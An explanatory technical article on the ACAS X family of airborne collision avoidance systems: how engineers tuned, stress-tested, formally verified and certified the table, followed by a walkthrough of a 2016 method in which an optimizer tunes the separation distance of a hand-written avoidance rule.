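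Turn advisories make up for the weaker climbs. They specify a target turn rate in degrees per second, and the system can issue them alone or with a vertical advisory. Combined manoeuvres fit poorly with the division of variables into controlled and uncontrolled. The horizontal table assumes that the system's advice does not affect vertical motion, and the vertical table assumes that it does not affect horizontal motion. Both assumptions fail when an aircraft climbs and turns on the system's advice. For instance, a climb can restore vertical separation before the time used to choose the turn from the horizontal table.

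Unlike TCAS, ACAS Xu also protects against aircraft without transponders, as *A Human-in-the-Loop Evaluation of ACAS Xu* describes, so it has to accept tracks from other sensors. The tables contain no sensor model, so a new sensor requires a new tracker but no change to the tables, although a less accurate sensor may require a lower penalty for issuing advisories to maintain the same level of safety. According to a NASA paper quoted in Inside Unmanned Systems' *Detect and Avoid Goes Autonomous*, ACAS Xu also gives earlier guidance for remaining well clear of traffic, which a pilot on board would do by eye.

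ACAS sXu must help small drones avoid each other as well as larger aircraft, in the presence of obstacles and terrain, according to R&D World's *Airborne Collision Avoidance System for Small Uncrewed Aircraft Systems*. An NMAC volume of 500 ft by 100 ft is far larger than two drones a few feet across, and a policy that kept aircraft out of it would force the drones to manoeuvre when they were in no danger of touching. A smaller volume avoids this but requires a finer grid. The 2011 grid has altitudes 100 ft apart, so only the level at zero lies within the NMAC limit of 100 ft, and the table could not represent a smaller limit.

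ACAS Xr applies the same approach to helicopters and similar aircraft. *Detect and Avoid and Collision Avoidance Flight Test Results with ACAS Xr* (Rorie and Smith, 2024) reports on a NASA flight-test series, completed in October 2023, that used a modified S-76B helicopter as the ownship. Rotorcraft can also slow down or hover, so advisories could include changes in speed. The studies that Katz and colleagues review found little benefit from such advisories in the short time available for collision avoidance, though they may be more useful earlier, for keeping aircraft separated.

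## How the ACAS X table was tested, analysed and approved

The ACAS X table has too many entries to check individually, so engineers and regulators judged it mainly by its behaviour. They simulated millions of encounters, and when they disliked the results, they changed the penalties used to compute the table and recomputed it. They also searched for rare failures, proved some advisories safe under stated assumptions, and tested the system in flight. Nearly all of this work concerned ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, which issues only vertical advisories.

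### Encounter models

Simulated encounters must resemble real ones, and each kind must occur about as often as it does in reality. To build an encounter model, as Katz and colleagues describe, engineers search radar recordings for close encounters between two aircraft, extract relevant variables such as altitude and speed, and fit a probability distribution to them. The distribution must preserve the relationships between variables. For example, aircraft tend to fly faster at high altitude, so a model that drew altitude and speed independently would put slow aircraft at high altitude.

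A Bayesian network represents such a distribution compactly by linking each variable only to those it directly depends on. Suppose a model has five variables, each divided into ten ranges. A table of every combination would need 99,999 independent probabilities. If one variable influences the other four and there are no other links, the network needs only 9 + 4 × 90 = 369, which engineers can estimate far more reliably from a limited number of recordings.

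Airspace models often consist of two networks. The first gives the probability of each starting situation for the ownship and the intruder. The second, a dynamic Bayesian network, gives the probability of each variable's next value given the current values. The simulator draws a starting situation from the first network, then applies the second repeatedly to move both aircraft forward in time. The American models used for ACAS X are based on nine months of Lincoln Laboratory radar data covering much of the continental United States.

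When controllers are handling both aircraft, their instructions make the two flight paths depend on each other, so a "correlated" model generates both paths together. An "uncorrelated" model represents aircraft flying by visual rules without a controller, and it generates each path separately before combining them. Researchers have built uncorrelated models for gliders, balloons, helicopter air ambulances and small drones, partly from sources other than radar, such as maps of infrastructure. Air taxis and other new types may have too little traffic to record, and Katz and colleagues say modellers must then rely on expert knowledge.

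### How many runs a rare event needs

In a Monte Carlo simulation, the computer draws N encounters from the model, runs the avoidance system in each, and divides the number of NMACs by N. If the true probability p is small, the standard error of the estimate, as a fraction of p, is about

1 ÷ √(N · p)

The expected number of NMACs is N · p, so reducing the error to 10% requires about 100 NMACs, and reducing it to 1% requires 10,000.

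*Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) reproduces results that the FAA presented to RTCA for a late prototype of ACAS Xa. The table shows these results for three sets of simulated encounters.

| Encounter set | Encounters | NMACs per million, TCAS 7.1 | NMACs per million, ACAS Xa | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lincoln Laboratory's correlated model | 5,956,128 | 218 | 174 | 20% |
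| SAVAL | 75,173,906 | 436 | 363 | 17% |
| SA01 | 100,000 | 41,060 | 18,730 | 54% |

The rates for Lincoln Laboratory's model correspond to about 1,300 near mid-air collisions with TCAS and 1,040 with ACAS Xa. Sampling error is about 3% for each count, so chance cannot explain the 20% difference. But the reduction ranges from 17% to 54% depending on the encounters used, a much larger uncertainty than the sampling error.

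These probabilities are fairly high because the sets contain mostly close encounters. Katz and colleagues give the example of an event with a probability of 10⁻⁹, which would occur on average once in a billion runs. Estimating that probability with an error of 10% would take 100 billion runs, or more than three years at a thousand encounters per second.

Importance sampling reduces this number by making dangerous encounters more common in the simulation than in the model, then correcting for the change. Each simulated encounter x receives a weight

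w(x) = (probability of x in the encounter model) ÷ (probability of x in the altered simulation)

and the estimate is the sum of the weights of the encounters that end in an NMAC, divided by N. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an NMAC can happen only if the intruder manoeuvres suddenly at the last moment. It does so in one encounter in a million, and one in a thousand of those ends in an NMAC, so p = 10⁻⁹. The altered simulation makes the sudden manoeuvre happen half the time.

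| | Ordinary sampling | Importance sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Encounters with a sudden manoeuvre | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 2 |
| Encounters that end in an NMAC | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Weight of each NMAC | 1 | 0.000002 |
| Runs needed for an error of 10% | 100 billion | 200,000 |

The saving depends on knowing which events lead to NMACs. Suppose that a second kind of NMAC, also with a probability of 10⁻⁹, happens without any sudden manoeuvre. This doubles the true risk, but a study of 200,000 runs has only about one chance in 10,000 of including an NMAC of the second kind. The method is still right on average over many studies, but almost every individual study would report half the true risk, with an apparently small error. In the rare study that did include an NMAC of the second kind, its weight of 2 would raise the estimate to about 10⁻⁵, which is 5,000 times too high.

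Katz and colleagues acknowledge that choosing a suitable sampling distribution can be difficult. In the cross-entropy method, the computer simulates a batch of encounters, refits the distribution to those that came closest to an NMAC, and repeats. This finds a good distribution for the failures that turn up early, but it can miss a different kind of failure that never appears in a batch.

### Fifteen months of tuning

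The FAA's contractors used simulation to revise the table as well as to evaluate it. Holland and colleagues describe nine rounds of revision over fifteen months. In each round, engineers computed a table, simulated it and TCAS on the same encounters, listed the areas where the new table did worse, and altered the cost function to correct them. They required ACAS X to match or beat TCAS on every measure. They estimated the risk ratio using encounters from the American model. To assess alerts, they replayed more than 100,000 real encounters that monitors had recorded around 21 busy American terminal areas, and examined hundreds of these individually.

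All nine tables had substantially lower risk ratios than TCAS, but pilots would have found the early ones intolerable. The first table reversed its advisories nearly five times as often as TCAS. In one encounter, it issued ten reversals in 21 seconds and still failed to separate the aircraft. The engineers raised the penalty for a reversal and made the penalty for any further reversal infinite, in effect adding a hand-written rule to the optimization. They judged a reversal acceptable only if the intruder had manoeuvred after the first advisory, since otherwise a better first advisory should have been available.

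The first three tables also alerted less often than TCAS but issued more climbs and descents, the advisories that disturb pilots and controllers most. The engineers raised the general penalty for alerting and added a penalty that grew with the difference between the aircraft's current vertical rate and the advised one. Later tables therefore relied more on milder advisories, such as levelling off.

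| Measure, compared with TCAS | First table | Ninth table |
|---|---|---|
| Reversals | nearly 5 times as many | 65–68% fewer |
| Advisories to cross the intruder's altitude | 54% more | 53% fewer |
| Disruptive climbs and descents | more | 28% fewer |
| All alerts | fewer | 50–59% fewer |

Holland and colleagues give two figures for some measures, which are shown here as ranges. The ninth table's risk ratio was 1.48%, compared with 3.60% for TCAS. The rate of induced NMACs, which would not have happened without the system, fell by half. Strengthened advisories increased by 6%, because ACAS X starts with the mildest advisory predicted to work and sometimes has to strengthen it. The TCAS risk ratio differs from those in the earlier study of version 7.1, although both studies used an American encounter model, so risk ratios are best compared within a single study.

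The tuning showed that a computed policy is much faster to revise than TCAS, whose version 7.1 had taken nearly six years to develop and validate although it contained only a few changes. But the engineers repeatedly adjusted the costs to improve results on the same measures and much the same data, so the final figures may overstate the table's performance. They also checked safety with a European encounter model, which partly guards against this. The optimizer's results also depended on the costs people gave it. Those costs led to the ten reversals, and people noticed the problem by looking at individual encounters.

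### Searching for the most likely failures

Monte Carlo simulation estimates how often a system fails but may produce too few failures to explain why. In 2015, Lee and colleagues introduced adaptive stress testing, which searches for the most probable sequence of events that ends in a failure. As part of the validation team, they applied it to ACAS X prototypes and reported the results to the developers.

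The method treats the search as a Markov decision process in which the actions are the random events of the encounter, such as an intruder's turn or change of climb rate, and the avoidance system is part of the environment. A reinforcement-learning algorithm, which improves its choices by trial and error, tries to maximize

Σ log p(step) + B if the encounter ends in an NMAC, or

Σ log p(step) − d if it does not

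where p(step) is the probability of each second's events, B is a bonus and d is the distance at closest approach. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so among encounters that end in an NMAC, the highest score belongs to the most probable. The miss distance guides the search towards an NMAC before it has found one.

The testers had ACAS X only as a compiled program with a hidden internal state, so the search algorithm, Monte Carlo tree search, could not set the state directly. It chose the seeds of the simulator's random-number generator instead. The same seeds always produce the same encounter, so the search can return to any earlier moment and try something different from there. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) attributes the choice to the complexity of the simulator, whose sensor, aircraft and pilot models would be hard to control one by one. The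 algorithm builds a tree of seed sequences, spending most of its effort on branches that have scored well but still returning to some that it has hardly tried.

Lee and colleagues ran the search from 100 starting situations with two aircraft and found an NMAC in 18. With three aircraft, they found one in 25 of 100. The starting situations were likely to lead to an NMAC and the algorithm then looked for the worst manoeuvres, so these figures are not failure rates. The two-aircraft result is useful for comparing the search with ordinary sampling, which found no NMACs in the same situations with the same computing time.

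Most of the two-aircraft failures had more than one cause, and several depended on timing. In one, the system advised a climb, but the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before the pilot responded. The pilot then began to climb from below the intruder, and the system reversed its advice too late. In other failures, one aircraft turned at about one and a half times the standard rate while the other descended fast, or one suddenly accelerated towards the other's altitude as they were about to pass.

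In some cases the pilot manoeuvred against the advisory during the response delay before complying. Lee and colleagues note that ACAS X resolved most of these cases unless the manoeuvre was very aggressive. They also say that such manoeuvres are very rare in practice, but the wrong-way responses recorded around Boston give some reason for caution about that claim.

The most important three-aircraft failure came from the coordination scheme, in which aircraft exchange messages in pairs. An aircraft that receives "do not climb" from one neighbour and "do not descend" from another normally stays level while the others go around it. The search found encounters in which all three aircraft received conflicting messages, so all three kept the same vertical rate and gained no separation. The developers already knew of this problem, which also affected TCAS, and were working on it.

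A second version of the method runs two simulators from the same seeds and rewards encounters in which one system fails and the other does not. Lee and colleagues ran it from 2,700 starting situations and kept the ten best sequences from each. They found 28 sequences, from 10 of the starting situations, in which a later ACAS Xa prototype had an NMAC and TCAS did not. A search for the reverse found 39 sequences, from 22 starting situations, in which only TCAS had an NMAC. These numbers are too small to rank the systems, but individual cases show a trade-off. ACAS X alerts later than TCAS, which avoids many unnecessary alerts but leaves less time to respond when an aircraft is climbing or descending fast. In one case, an aircraft was turning while climbing at more than 4,800 ft/min, and TCAS prevented the NMAC by alerting both crews earlier. In other cases, TCAS failed because its reversals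 and the pilots' delayed responses were badly timed relative to each other, which in one instance made the aircraft cross in altitude three times.

A search that finds no NMAC does not show that a situation is safe, because the algorithm may have missed one. The experiments assumed perfect sensors and pilots who always responded after exactly five seconds, or three for a later advisory, so the search could not find failures that depend on a bad bearing estimate or a slow pilot.

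### Proving when an advisory is safe

Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015), in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, worked with the ACAS X developers to determine in which situations an advisory prevents every possible NMAC, which simulation cannot establish. They modelled the encounter as a hybrid system, which combines continuous motion (the flight of two aircraft) with discrete decisions (the advisories). For each advisory, they derived a safe region, a set of relative positions and velocities from which the ownship cannot have an NMAC if its pilot follows the advisory.

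The region for a climb advisory comes from the least that an obedient pilot can do. Suppose that the ownship's vertical rate is v, the target rate is u, and the pilot accelerates upwards at a, which is a quarter of gravity. After t seconds the ownship has gained a height of

h(t) = v·t + ½·a·t² until it reaches the target rate, and

h(t) = u·t − (u − v)² ÷ (2a) afterwards.

A pilot who accelerates harder or climbs faster will be above the path h(t). The intruder is therefore in the safe region if, at every future moment, it is more than 500 ft away horizontally or more than 100 ft below h(t).

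For example, suppose two aircraft are flying level and head-on at the same altitude when the system advises the ownship to climb at 1,500 ft/min, or 25 ft/s. If the ownship accelerates at a quarter of gravity, about 8 ft/s², its height in feet above the intruder is h(t) = 25t − 39 once it reaches the target rate. It is 100 ft above the intruder after 5.6 seconds. The advisory is provably safe if the aircraft will take at least that long to come within 500 ft of each other horizontally.

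Pilots do not respond immediately, so Jeannin and colleagues also derived regions for a delayed response. They assumed the pilot could accelerate up or down at up to a third of gravitational acceleration during the delay, since nothing in the model prevents it. The assumption about the delay has a very large effect in the same example.

| What the pilot may do | Time needed for the climb to be provably safe |
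|---|---|
| Responds at once | 5.6 s |
| Stays level for 5 s, then responds | 10.6 s |
| Accelerates downwards at a third of gravity for 5 s, then responds | 29.7 s |

In the last case, the ownship is descending at more than 3,000 ft/min by the time the pilot responds, and it must regain the lost height before it can pass above the intruder. Few pilots would fly this way, but a proof that covers all permitted behaviour has to include it. ACAS X typically issues its advisories 20 to 40 seconds before a potential collision, so some reasonable advisories will fall outside such a cautious region.

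The theorem concerns a loop in which the system keeps its present advisory or chooses any other whose safe region contains the intruder, the pilot chooses any vertical acceleration that complies with the advisory, and the aircraft move for any length of time. If the intruder starts in the safe region, no number of repetitions can produce an NMAC. Jeannin and colleagues proved this in KeYmaera, a program that checks each step of a proof about a hybrid system.

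The definition of the safe region refers to every future moment, which suits the proof but is awkward to test on billions of states. The researchers therefore worked out the region's boundary by hand as a set of inequalities and used KeYmaera to prove that these are equivalent to the original definition. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) reuses this theorem as an example of how a proof about one form of a system can carry over to another.

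The proof depends on strong assumptions. The system has exact positions and velocities for both aircraft. There is only one intruder, which flies in a straight line at a constant speed and vertical rate and has no avoidance system. The ownship neither turns nor changes its horizontal speed, and its pilot complies within the assumed delay and with at least the assumed acceleration. Jeannin and colleagues justify these restrictions by arguing that most aircraft fly straight most of the time, so ACAS X should at least handle such encounters. But many of the failures found in adaptive stress testing involved turns or sudden vertical manoeuvres, which the model excludes. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) partly relaxes the restrictions by letting the intruder make its own decisions, including ones that interfere with the ownship's escape.

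### Comparing the table with the safe regions

ACAS X takes its advisories from a table that engineers computed independently of the proof about safe regions, so Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues had to check whether the table's advisory lay within the proven region in each state. They began with Run 12, the July 2014 version of the table, and examined 4,461,600 head-on states in which no advisory was yet in force. In about 1% of them, the table's advisory did not meet the safety condition. In 11,524 of these states, no advisory could have met it because the intruder was already too close. In the other 32,782, a different advisory was provably safe.

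Many of these states were harmless, because the system can correct a weak first advisory a few seconds later. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, therefore added a looser condition, calling an advisory "safeable" if a later advisory can still prevent an NMAC. They checked Run 13 of the table against both conditions, using 16 combinations of pilot delay and acceleration. The check covered the full set of more than 648 billion states and took about eight days on 480 processor cores.

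| Table and condition | States checked | Another advisory met the condition, but the table's did not | No advisory met the condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 12, safe | 4.46 million | 32,782 | 11,524 |
| Run 13, safe | about 196 billion | 14.8–15.5 billion | 10.4–13.5 billion |
| Run 13, safeable | about 648 billion | 32–899 million | 11.0–14.2 billion |

The states in the third column are the counterexamples. Under the safe condition, they make up about 8% of the states checked in Run 13, compared with at most 0.14% under the safeable condition. So most of the apparent errors were advisories that the system could still correct.

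In one counterexample, the table's first advisory turned a safe encounter into a dangerous one. The ownship was climbing at 1,980 ft/min towards an intruder 600 ft above it, which was descending at 1,500 ft/min. The aircraft were 4,000 ft apart horizontally and closing at 200 ft/s, so they would pass in 20 seconds. If neither pilot had done anything, the ownship would have climbed through the intruder's altitude and passed about 560 ft above it. The table advised "do not climb". A pilot who obeyed at once would have levelled off after gaining about 68 ft, while the intruder descended 500 ft, leaving 32 ft between them. A later advisory might have corrected this. The ACAS X team had independently found the same behaviour in simulation and was correcting it.

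The cases that remain under the safeable condition are more worrying, because no later advisory was guaranteed to correct them. In one, both aircraft were descending, 300 ft apart vertically, and closing so slowly that they would stay within 500 ft horizontally for seven seconds. The table's advisory was for the ownship's pilot to maintain a descent of 2,000 ft/min. Even the strongest descent available, 2,500 ft/min, was too slow to escape below the intruder, and after the pilot's delay it was too late to go above. An immediate "do not descend" or "climb" advisory would have worked. The researchers turned such states into short test encounters for the developers.

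The counterexample counts do not measure risk. They weight every grid state equally, although some are common in real traffic and others may never occur. A state is a counterexample only if some advisory would have been provably safe there, so a harsher assumption can lower the count by leaving no advisory provably safe. The conditions are also sufficient but not necessary for safety, so an advisory that fails one may still be safe.

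Jeannin and colleagues describe the comparison as a thorough test rather than a verification of ACAS X. They checked the table at its grid points, but in flight the system interpolates between points and averages over uncertain states, so an advisory could be safe at every corner of a grid cell and wrong in the middle. The comparison also left out the online costs for low altitude and coordination. Its main advantage is its independence from the designers' model. An earlier analysis by von Essen and Giannakopoulou used the same kind of Markov decision process as the designers, so it shared many of their simplifications. Jeannin and colleagues instead derived the safe regions from continuous equations of motion, and engineers can reuse those regions unchanged when the table changes.

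### Flight tests

During development, the team flew 279 scripted encounters in two major series of flight tests. For safety, the scripts kept the aircraft separated at all times. Even 279 random encounters would have been too few to demonstrate the risk ratio, because Lincoln Laboratory's model implies only one NMAC in about 5,700 encounters with ACAS Xa. According to Katz and colleagues, the team used measurements from the flights to update and validate its simulation tools, learned what pilots thought of the alerts, and identified several performance problems to correct.

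ACAS Xa then flew in ordinary traffic across the United States for a nine-month operational evaluation. The evaluation was meant to show whether the alerts were acceptable in real operations, which scripted tests could not reproduce. The results led to changes in the logic for traffic alerts, which prompt the crew to look for another aircraft, and in the trackers that estimate the other aircraft's motion. Neither is part of the optimized table, but even a well-tested policy can perform badly if the components that feed it are faulty. The equivalent trial of TCAS had also exposed surveillance problems and led its designers to raise the altitude below which it does not issue certain alerts.

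### What the standard fixes

RTCA accepted ACAS X as the successor to TCAS on 20 September 2018. The first standard was DO-385, and the FAA's slides on collision-avoidance systems list its revision, DO-385A, as the latest. GlobalSpec, a catalogue of technical standards, dates the European counterpart, ED-256A, to June 2023. The FAA's equipment approval for ACAS Xa is TSO-C219.

The standard contains the logic, written as code in the Julia language, and manufacturers' units look up advisories in the table supplied with it. This largely settles the manufacturers' difficulty with DO-178C, because the standard gives them an independent statement of the correct values. They can test a unit by comparing its output with that of the published logic, without judging whether the advisory was wise. The committee and the regulators must judge that before publication, mainly by comparing the logic's measured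 risk ratio, alert rate, and frequency of reversals and altitude crossings with those of TCAS. The design team reported these figures regularly to the RTCA and EUROCAE committees, which also discussed evaluations by independent groups.

Manufacturers may depart from the published design in some respects. According to the text of DO-385 that GlobalSpec reproduces, they must meet every requirement that lets different units work together, but requirements that only reflect the chosen implementation may be waived if the manufacturer shows equivalent performance. A manufacturer could therefore represent the logic differently, though it would have to produce much of the evidence itself.

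An approved table can still be revised. In December 2019, the committee discussed a change that FAA officials wanted to include in the coming equipment approval and in any later amendment to DO-385 (RTCA, 2020). In Europe, EUROCONTROL separately evaluated a proposed change in its *European ACAS Xa CP1 validation report* (2022). In November 2022, before fixing the scope of DO-385A, the committee reviewed the latest performance results and the changes that had accumulated during work on the versions for unmanned aircraft (RTCA, 2023). Problems found in the drone versions could thus lead to corrections in the airliner version.

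Monitoring continues after a system enters service. Each time TCAS or ACAS X issues an advisory to manoeuvre, it broadcasts a report. Researchers and regulators collect these reports, along with surveillance data on nearby aircraft, and can use them to find faults in the logic, the procedures or the training.

### Errors that the tests can miss

A poor encounter model is the harder problem to detect from simulation alone. If sudden manoeuvres in the invented example above really happen ten times in a million encounters rather than once, the NMAC probability is ten times the estimate, and additional runs only make the wrong estimate more precise. The risk ratio is less sensitive to some mistakes. If the model produces too many close encounters of every kind, the probabilities with and without the system rise by the same factor, and their ratio stays the same. An error in the mix of encounters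 does not cancel out like this. With only one aircraft equipped, the risk ratio of TCAS was nearly twice as high in the European model as in the American one, a far larger difference than any sampling error.

The pilot model matters as much, and the ACAS X tuning assumed a standard pilot response that crews around Boston often did not give. An unmanned aircraft that responds automatically fits this assumption better, but the model of its surroundings may be worse. Drones fly where radar coverage is poor and traffic patterns are still changing, and an expert's guess about future traffic cannot yet be checked against recordings.

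Failures in rare states can be missed because both the stress tests and the proofs assumed perfect sensors. Only ordinary simulation could reveal a failure that needs an unusual manoeuvre and a large tracking error at the same moment, and it is the method least likely to produce one. Every change to the table can create new failures, so the developers have to repeat the simulations and searches after each revision. The proven regions remain valid after a revision, but they assume that the ownship flies straight, so they do not cover the turn advisories of ACAS Xu.

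## Letting an optimizer tune a trusted rule: the 2016 method

ACAS X needed years of simulation, searching and proof before approval, largely because nobody can judge its table by reading it. In *Optimized and Trusted Collision Avoidance for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, Sunberg, Kochenderfer and Pavone (2016) proposed a way to keep most of the logic readable. A simple hand-written rule, called a trusted resolution logic (TRL), decides where the aircraft should head. Dynamic programming chooses only one number in the rule, the separation distance D, and updates it at every time step. They argue that a rule approved for a range of D should stay trusted when an optimizer varies D within that range. In their simulations, the tuned rule turned the aircraft off course less often than the same rule with a fixed D, at equal risk.

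The optimizer varies D because the rule assumes the intruder will fly straight. Real intruders turn, so a designer who has to fix D in advance must make it large, and the ownship then leaves its course to avoid many aircraft that would have passed safely. The optimizer's task is to identify the encounters where a large D is useful.

### The hand-written rule

Both aircraft fly at constant speed in the horizontal plane. For each of a set of possible ownship headings, the rule predicts how close the two aircraft would come if the ownship changed to that heading immediately and both then flew straight. It picks the heading closest to the direction of the goal among those that keep the aircraft at least D apart.

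The prediction needs only the relative position r (intruder minus ownship) and the relative velocity u (the intruder's velocity minus the ownship's velocity on the candidate heading). After τ seconds the separation is |r + τu|. Setting the derivative of its square to zero gives the time of closest approach, and from it the miss distance:

τ_min = max{ −(r · u) ÷ (u · u), 0 }

d_min = |r + τ_min·u|

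The zero covers aircraft that are already moving apart, whose closest approach is now. Sunberg and colleagues give an equivalent formula that uses only the intruder's coordinates. It is correct only when the ownship is at the origin, so anyone programming it must first subtract the ownship's position from the intruder's.

Their Algorithm 1 then runs as follows, given the current state and a value of D:

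1. List the candidate headings ψ + nπ/N for n = −N, …, N, where ψ is the ownship's present heading.
2. Compute d_min for each candidate, and call the largest value D*.
3. If D* is at least D, keep every candidate whose d_min is at least D.
4. If D* is less than D, no heading gives the required separation, so keep only the candidates whose d_min equals D*.
5. Return the remaining candidate closest to the direction of the goal.

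A low-level controller then turns the ownship towards the returned heading, and the whole calculation repeats at the next step.

Anyone rebuilding the rule has to add a way to break ties between equal left and right turns, because the algorithm doesn't include one. The candidate headings are measured from the present heading, not from the direction of the goal. With candidates every 10 degrees, an ownship that has turned 18.7 degrees off course can return only to within 1.3 degrees of its course at the next decision.

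### A worked example

Suppose the ownship is at (0, 0), flying at 30 m/s towards a goal at (1000, 0), with distances in metres. The x-axis points north and the y-axis east, so a negative heading is a turn to the left. The intruder is at (900, 200), flying south at 60 m/s. The candidate headings are 10 degrees apart.

If the ownship holds its course, the intruder passes 200 m to its right after 10 seconds. If the ownship flies a heading of −10 degrees instead, its velocity is (29.5, −5.2) and the intruder's velocity relative to it is (−89.5, 5.2). The closest approach then comes after 9.9 seconds, when the intruder is 14.6 m north and 251.5 m east of the ownship, a miss distance of 252 m.

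Sunberg and colleagues let the optimizer choose D from five values: 1, 1.5, 2, 3 and 4 times the NMAC radius of 500 ft (152.4 m). Repeating the calculation for each value gives the following choices.

| D | Heading returned | Predicted miss distance | Miss distance with 10° less turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 152.4 m | 0° | 200 m | – |
| 228.6 m | −10° | 252 m | 200 m |
| 304.8 m | −30° | 352 m | 303 m |
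| 457.2 m | −60° | 484 m | 443 m |
| 609.6 m | −110° | 618 m | 603 m |

For D = 304.8 m, a 20-degree turn falls short by about 2 m, so the rule returns a 30-degree turn. A right turn would cross in front of the intruder, and no right turn gives more than 277 m. A heading of −120 degrees gives the largest distance, 623 m. If D were 700 m, no heading would satisfy it, so step 4 would return −120 degrees.

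The predictions are too favourable for large turns because they ignore the time it takes to turn. The ownship can turn at most 18.7 degrees per second, so a turn of 110 degrees takes 5.9 seconds. If it makes that turn and then flies straight, the intruder passes 508 m away instead of the predicted 618 m. The optimizer can allow for this because the simulations it learns from include the turn-rate limit.

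### The encounter as a Markov decision process

The state has six continuous variables (the position and heading of each aircraft) and a yes-or-no variable, *dev*, that records whether the ownship has already left its course. The action is the value of D. The encounter ends when the ownship reaches the goal or when an NMAC occurs, defined here as the aircraft coming within 500 ft of each other horizontally.

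The model leaves out altitude because Sunberg and colleagues expected small drones to rely on turns. Many small drones climb poorly, and the FAA's 2015 proposed rules would have limited drones under 55 lb to altitudes below 500 ft. Sunberg and colleagues also assumed a perfect sensor and an intruder that never reacts to the ownship.

An aircraft with speed v and heading ψ that turns at a constant rate ω for one time step Δt moves along an arc:

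x′ = x + v·[sin(ψ + ωΔt) − sin ψ] ÷ ω

y′ = y − v·[cos(ψ + ωΔt) − cos ψ] ÷ ω

ψ′ = ψ + ωΔt

When ω is zero, the aircraft moves v·Δt straight ahead. The ownship turns by banking, and a bank angle φ gives a turn rate of g·tan φ ÷ v, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. A 45-degree bank at 30 m/s gives the limit of 18.7 degrees per second. In the model, the ownship changes its bank angle instantly, because a gradual roll would add another variable to the state.

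At every step, the simulation draws the intruder's turn rate from a normal distribution with mean zero and a standard deviation of 10 degrees per second. With one-second steps, the intruder's heading after 10 seconds has a standard deviation of about 32 degrees, and its sideways position is uncertain by nearly 200 m. In the worked example, where the intruder would pass 200 m away on a straight path, an ownship that never turned would have roughly a one in three chance of an NMAC. But the ownship can watch for a few seconds and turn only if the intruder comes its way.

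The reward for each step is

R(s, D) = −1 + 100·[at the goal] − 100·[first deviation] − λ·[NMAC]

where each bracket is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The penalty for deviating is the same whether the turn is 10 degrees or 110. Sunberg and colleagues chose this form because any departure from the plan may upset a schedule, abort a mission or require a person to monitor the flight. The penalty applies only once per encounter, which is why the state has to include *dev*. After the first turn, further turns cost only the time they take.

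The weight λ sets the balance between safety and needless turns. An NMAC incurs a penalty of λ and ends the encounter, which forfeits the 100 points for reaching the goal. Ignoring the small time penalty, a first deviation is worth making if it lowers the probability of an NMAC by more than 100 ÷ (λ + 100). This threshold is 50% for λ = 100, about 9% for λ = 1,000 and 1% for λ = 10,000. The 1% threshold is close to the one for a first advisory in the first version of the ACAS X prototype. Sunberg and colleagues computed a separate policy for each of six values of λ and compared the results, because nobody can know in advance which value produces a given risk ratio.

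| Parameter | Value |
|---|---|
| Ownship speed | 30 m/s |
| Maximum turn rate of the ownship | 18.7°/s |
| Intruder speed | 60 m/s |
| Standard deviation of the intruder's turn rate | 10°/s |
| NMAC radius | 500 ft (152.4 m) |
| Cost per step | 1 |
| Reward for reaching the goal | 100 |
| Cost of the first deviation | 100 |
| NMAC penalty λ | 100 to 31,600 |
| States sampled per round of value iteration | 10,000 |
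| Random draws per expected value | 20 |
| Rounds of value iteration | 35 |
| States sampled for the post-decision fit | 50,000 |

The paper omits the length of a time step, the number of candidate headings, the radius of the goal and the spacing of the grids described below. Readers would have to take these values from the Julia code that Sunberg and colleagues published, or choose their own.

### Projected value iteration, step by step

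With six continuous variables, 20 grid points per variable would mean 64 million points, even before counting *dev*. Sunberg and colleagues instead represent the value function as a weighted sum of 1,813 features:

V(s) ≈ β(s) · θ

Here β(s) is the list of feature values for state s and θ is the list of weights. Each round of the computation replaces the weights θₖ with better ones, θₖ₊₁:

1. Draw 10,000 states at random, uniformly over the state space.
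2. For each state, draw 20 random turn rates w₁, …, w₂₀ for the intruder, and compute where each would take it in one step.
3. For each of the five values of D, run the TRL and move the ownship one step. This takes one simulation per value, because the ownship's motion has no randomness.
4. Combine each of the five ownship positions with the 20 intruder positions, and average the current estimates of their value. Add the immediate reward.
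5. Keep the highest of the five totals as the target for that state:

 v[n] = max over D of { R(sₙ, D) + (1/20)·Σ β(F(sₙ, D, wₘ)) · θₖ }

 where F gives the next state.
6. Choose θₖ₊₁ to minimize the sum of squared differences between β(sₙ) · θₖ₊₁ and v[n] over the 10,000 states.

Steps 1 to 5 are an ordinary Bellman backup, except that they cover only sampled states and estimate the average from 20 draws. Step 6 is the projection, which uses least squares to find the weighted sum of features closest to the targets, since usually none matches them exactly.

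Some invented numbers show how a target arises. In the worked example, suppose one step lasts a second, the controller turns as fast as it can, and the ownship has not yet deviated. Turning to a heading of −30, −60 or −110 degrees takes more than a second, so after one step the ownship is at −18.7 degrees in all three cases. The five values of D therefore lead to only three different outcomes.

| D | Heading after 1 s | Average value of next state | Immediate reward | Total |
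|---|---|---|---|---|
| 152.4 m | 0° | −40 | −1 | −41 |
| 228.6 m | −10° | 10 | −101 | −91 |
| 304.8 m or more | −18.7° | 45 | −101 | −56 |

The target is −41, the value of continuing straight ahead. Both turns lead to better positions, but not by enough to offset the penalty of 100 for the first deviation. If the average value of continuing had been −80, the hard left turn would have been the best choice.

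Each round involves a million combinations of state, D and random draw, so all 35 rounds involve 35 million. If the weights start at zero, the estimate after k rounds represents the reward obtainable in the next k steps, so 35 rounds cover 35 one-second steps. This is slightly more than the 33 seconds the ownship needs to fly 1,000 m.

The average of 20 random draws is noisy, with a standard error of about 22% of the standard deviation of the individual values. Taking the maximum of noisy averages tends to overstate the result, but the method uses the same 20 intruder turns for all five values of D, so much of the noise cancels in the comparison. Fitting over many states smooths the targets further.

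### The features, and why they come in two groups

Most of the 1,813 features are interpolation weights like those used to read the ACAS X table. Each grid point has one such feature, and that feature's fitted weight θ is the point's contribution to the value.

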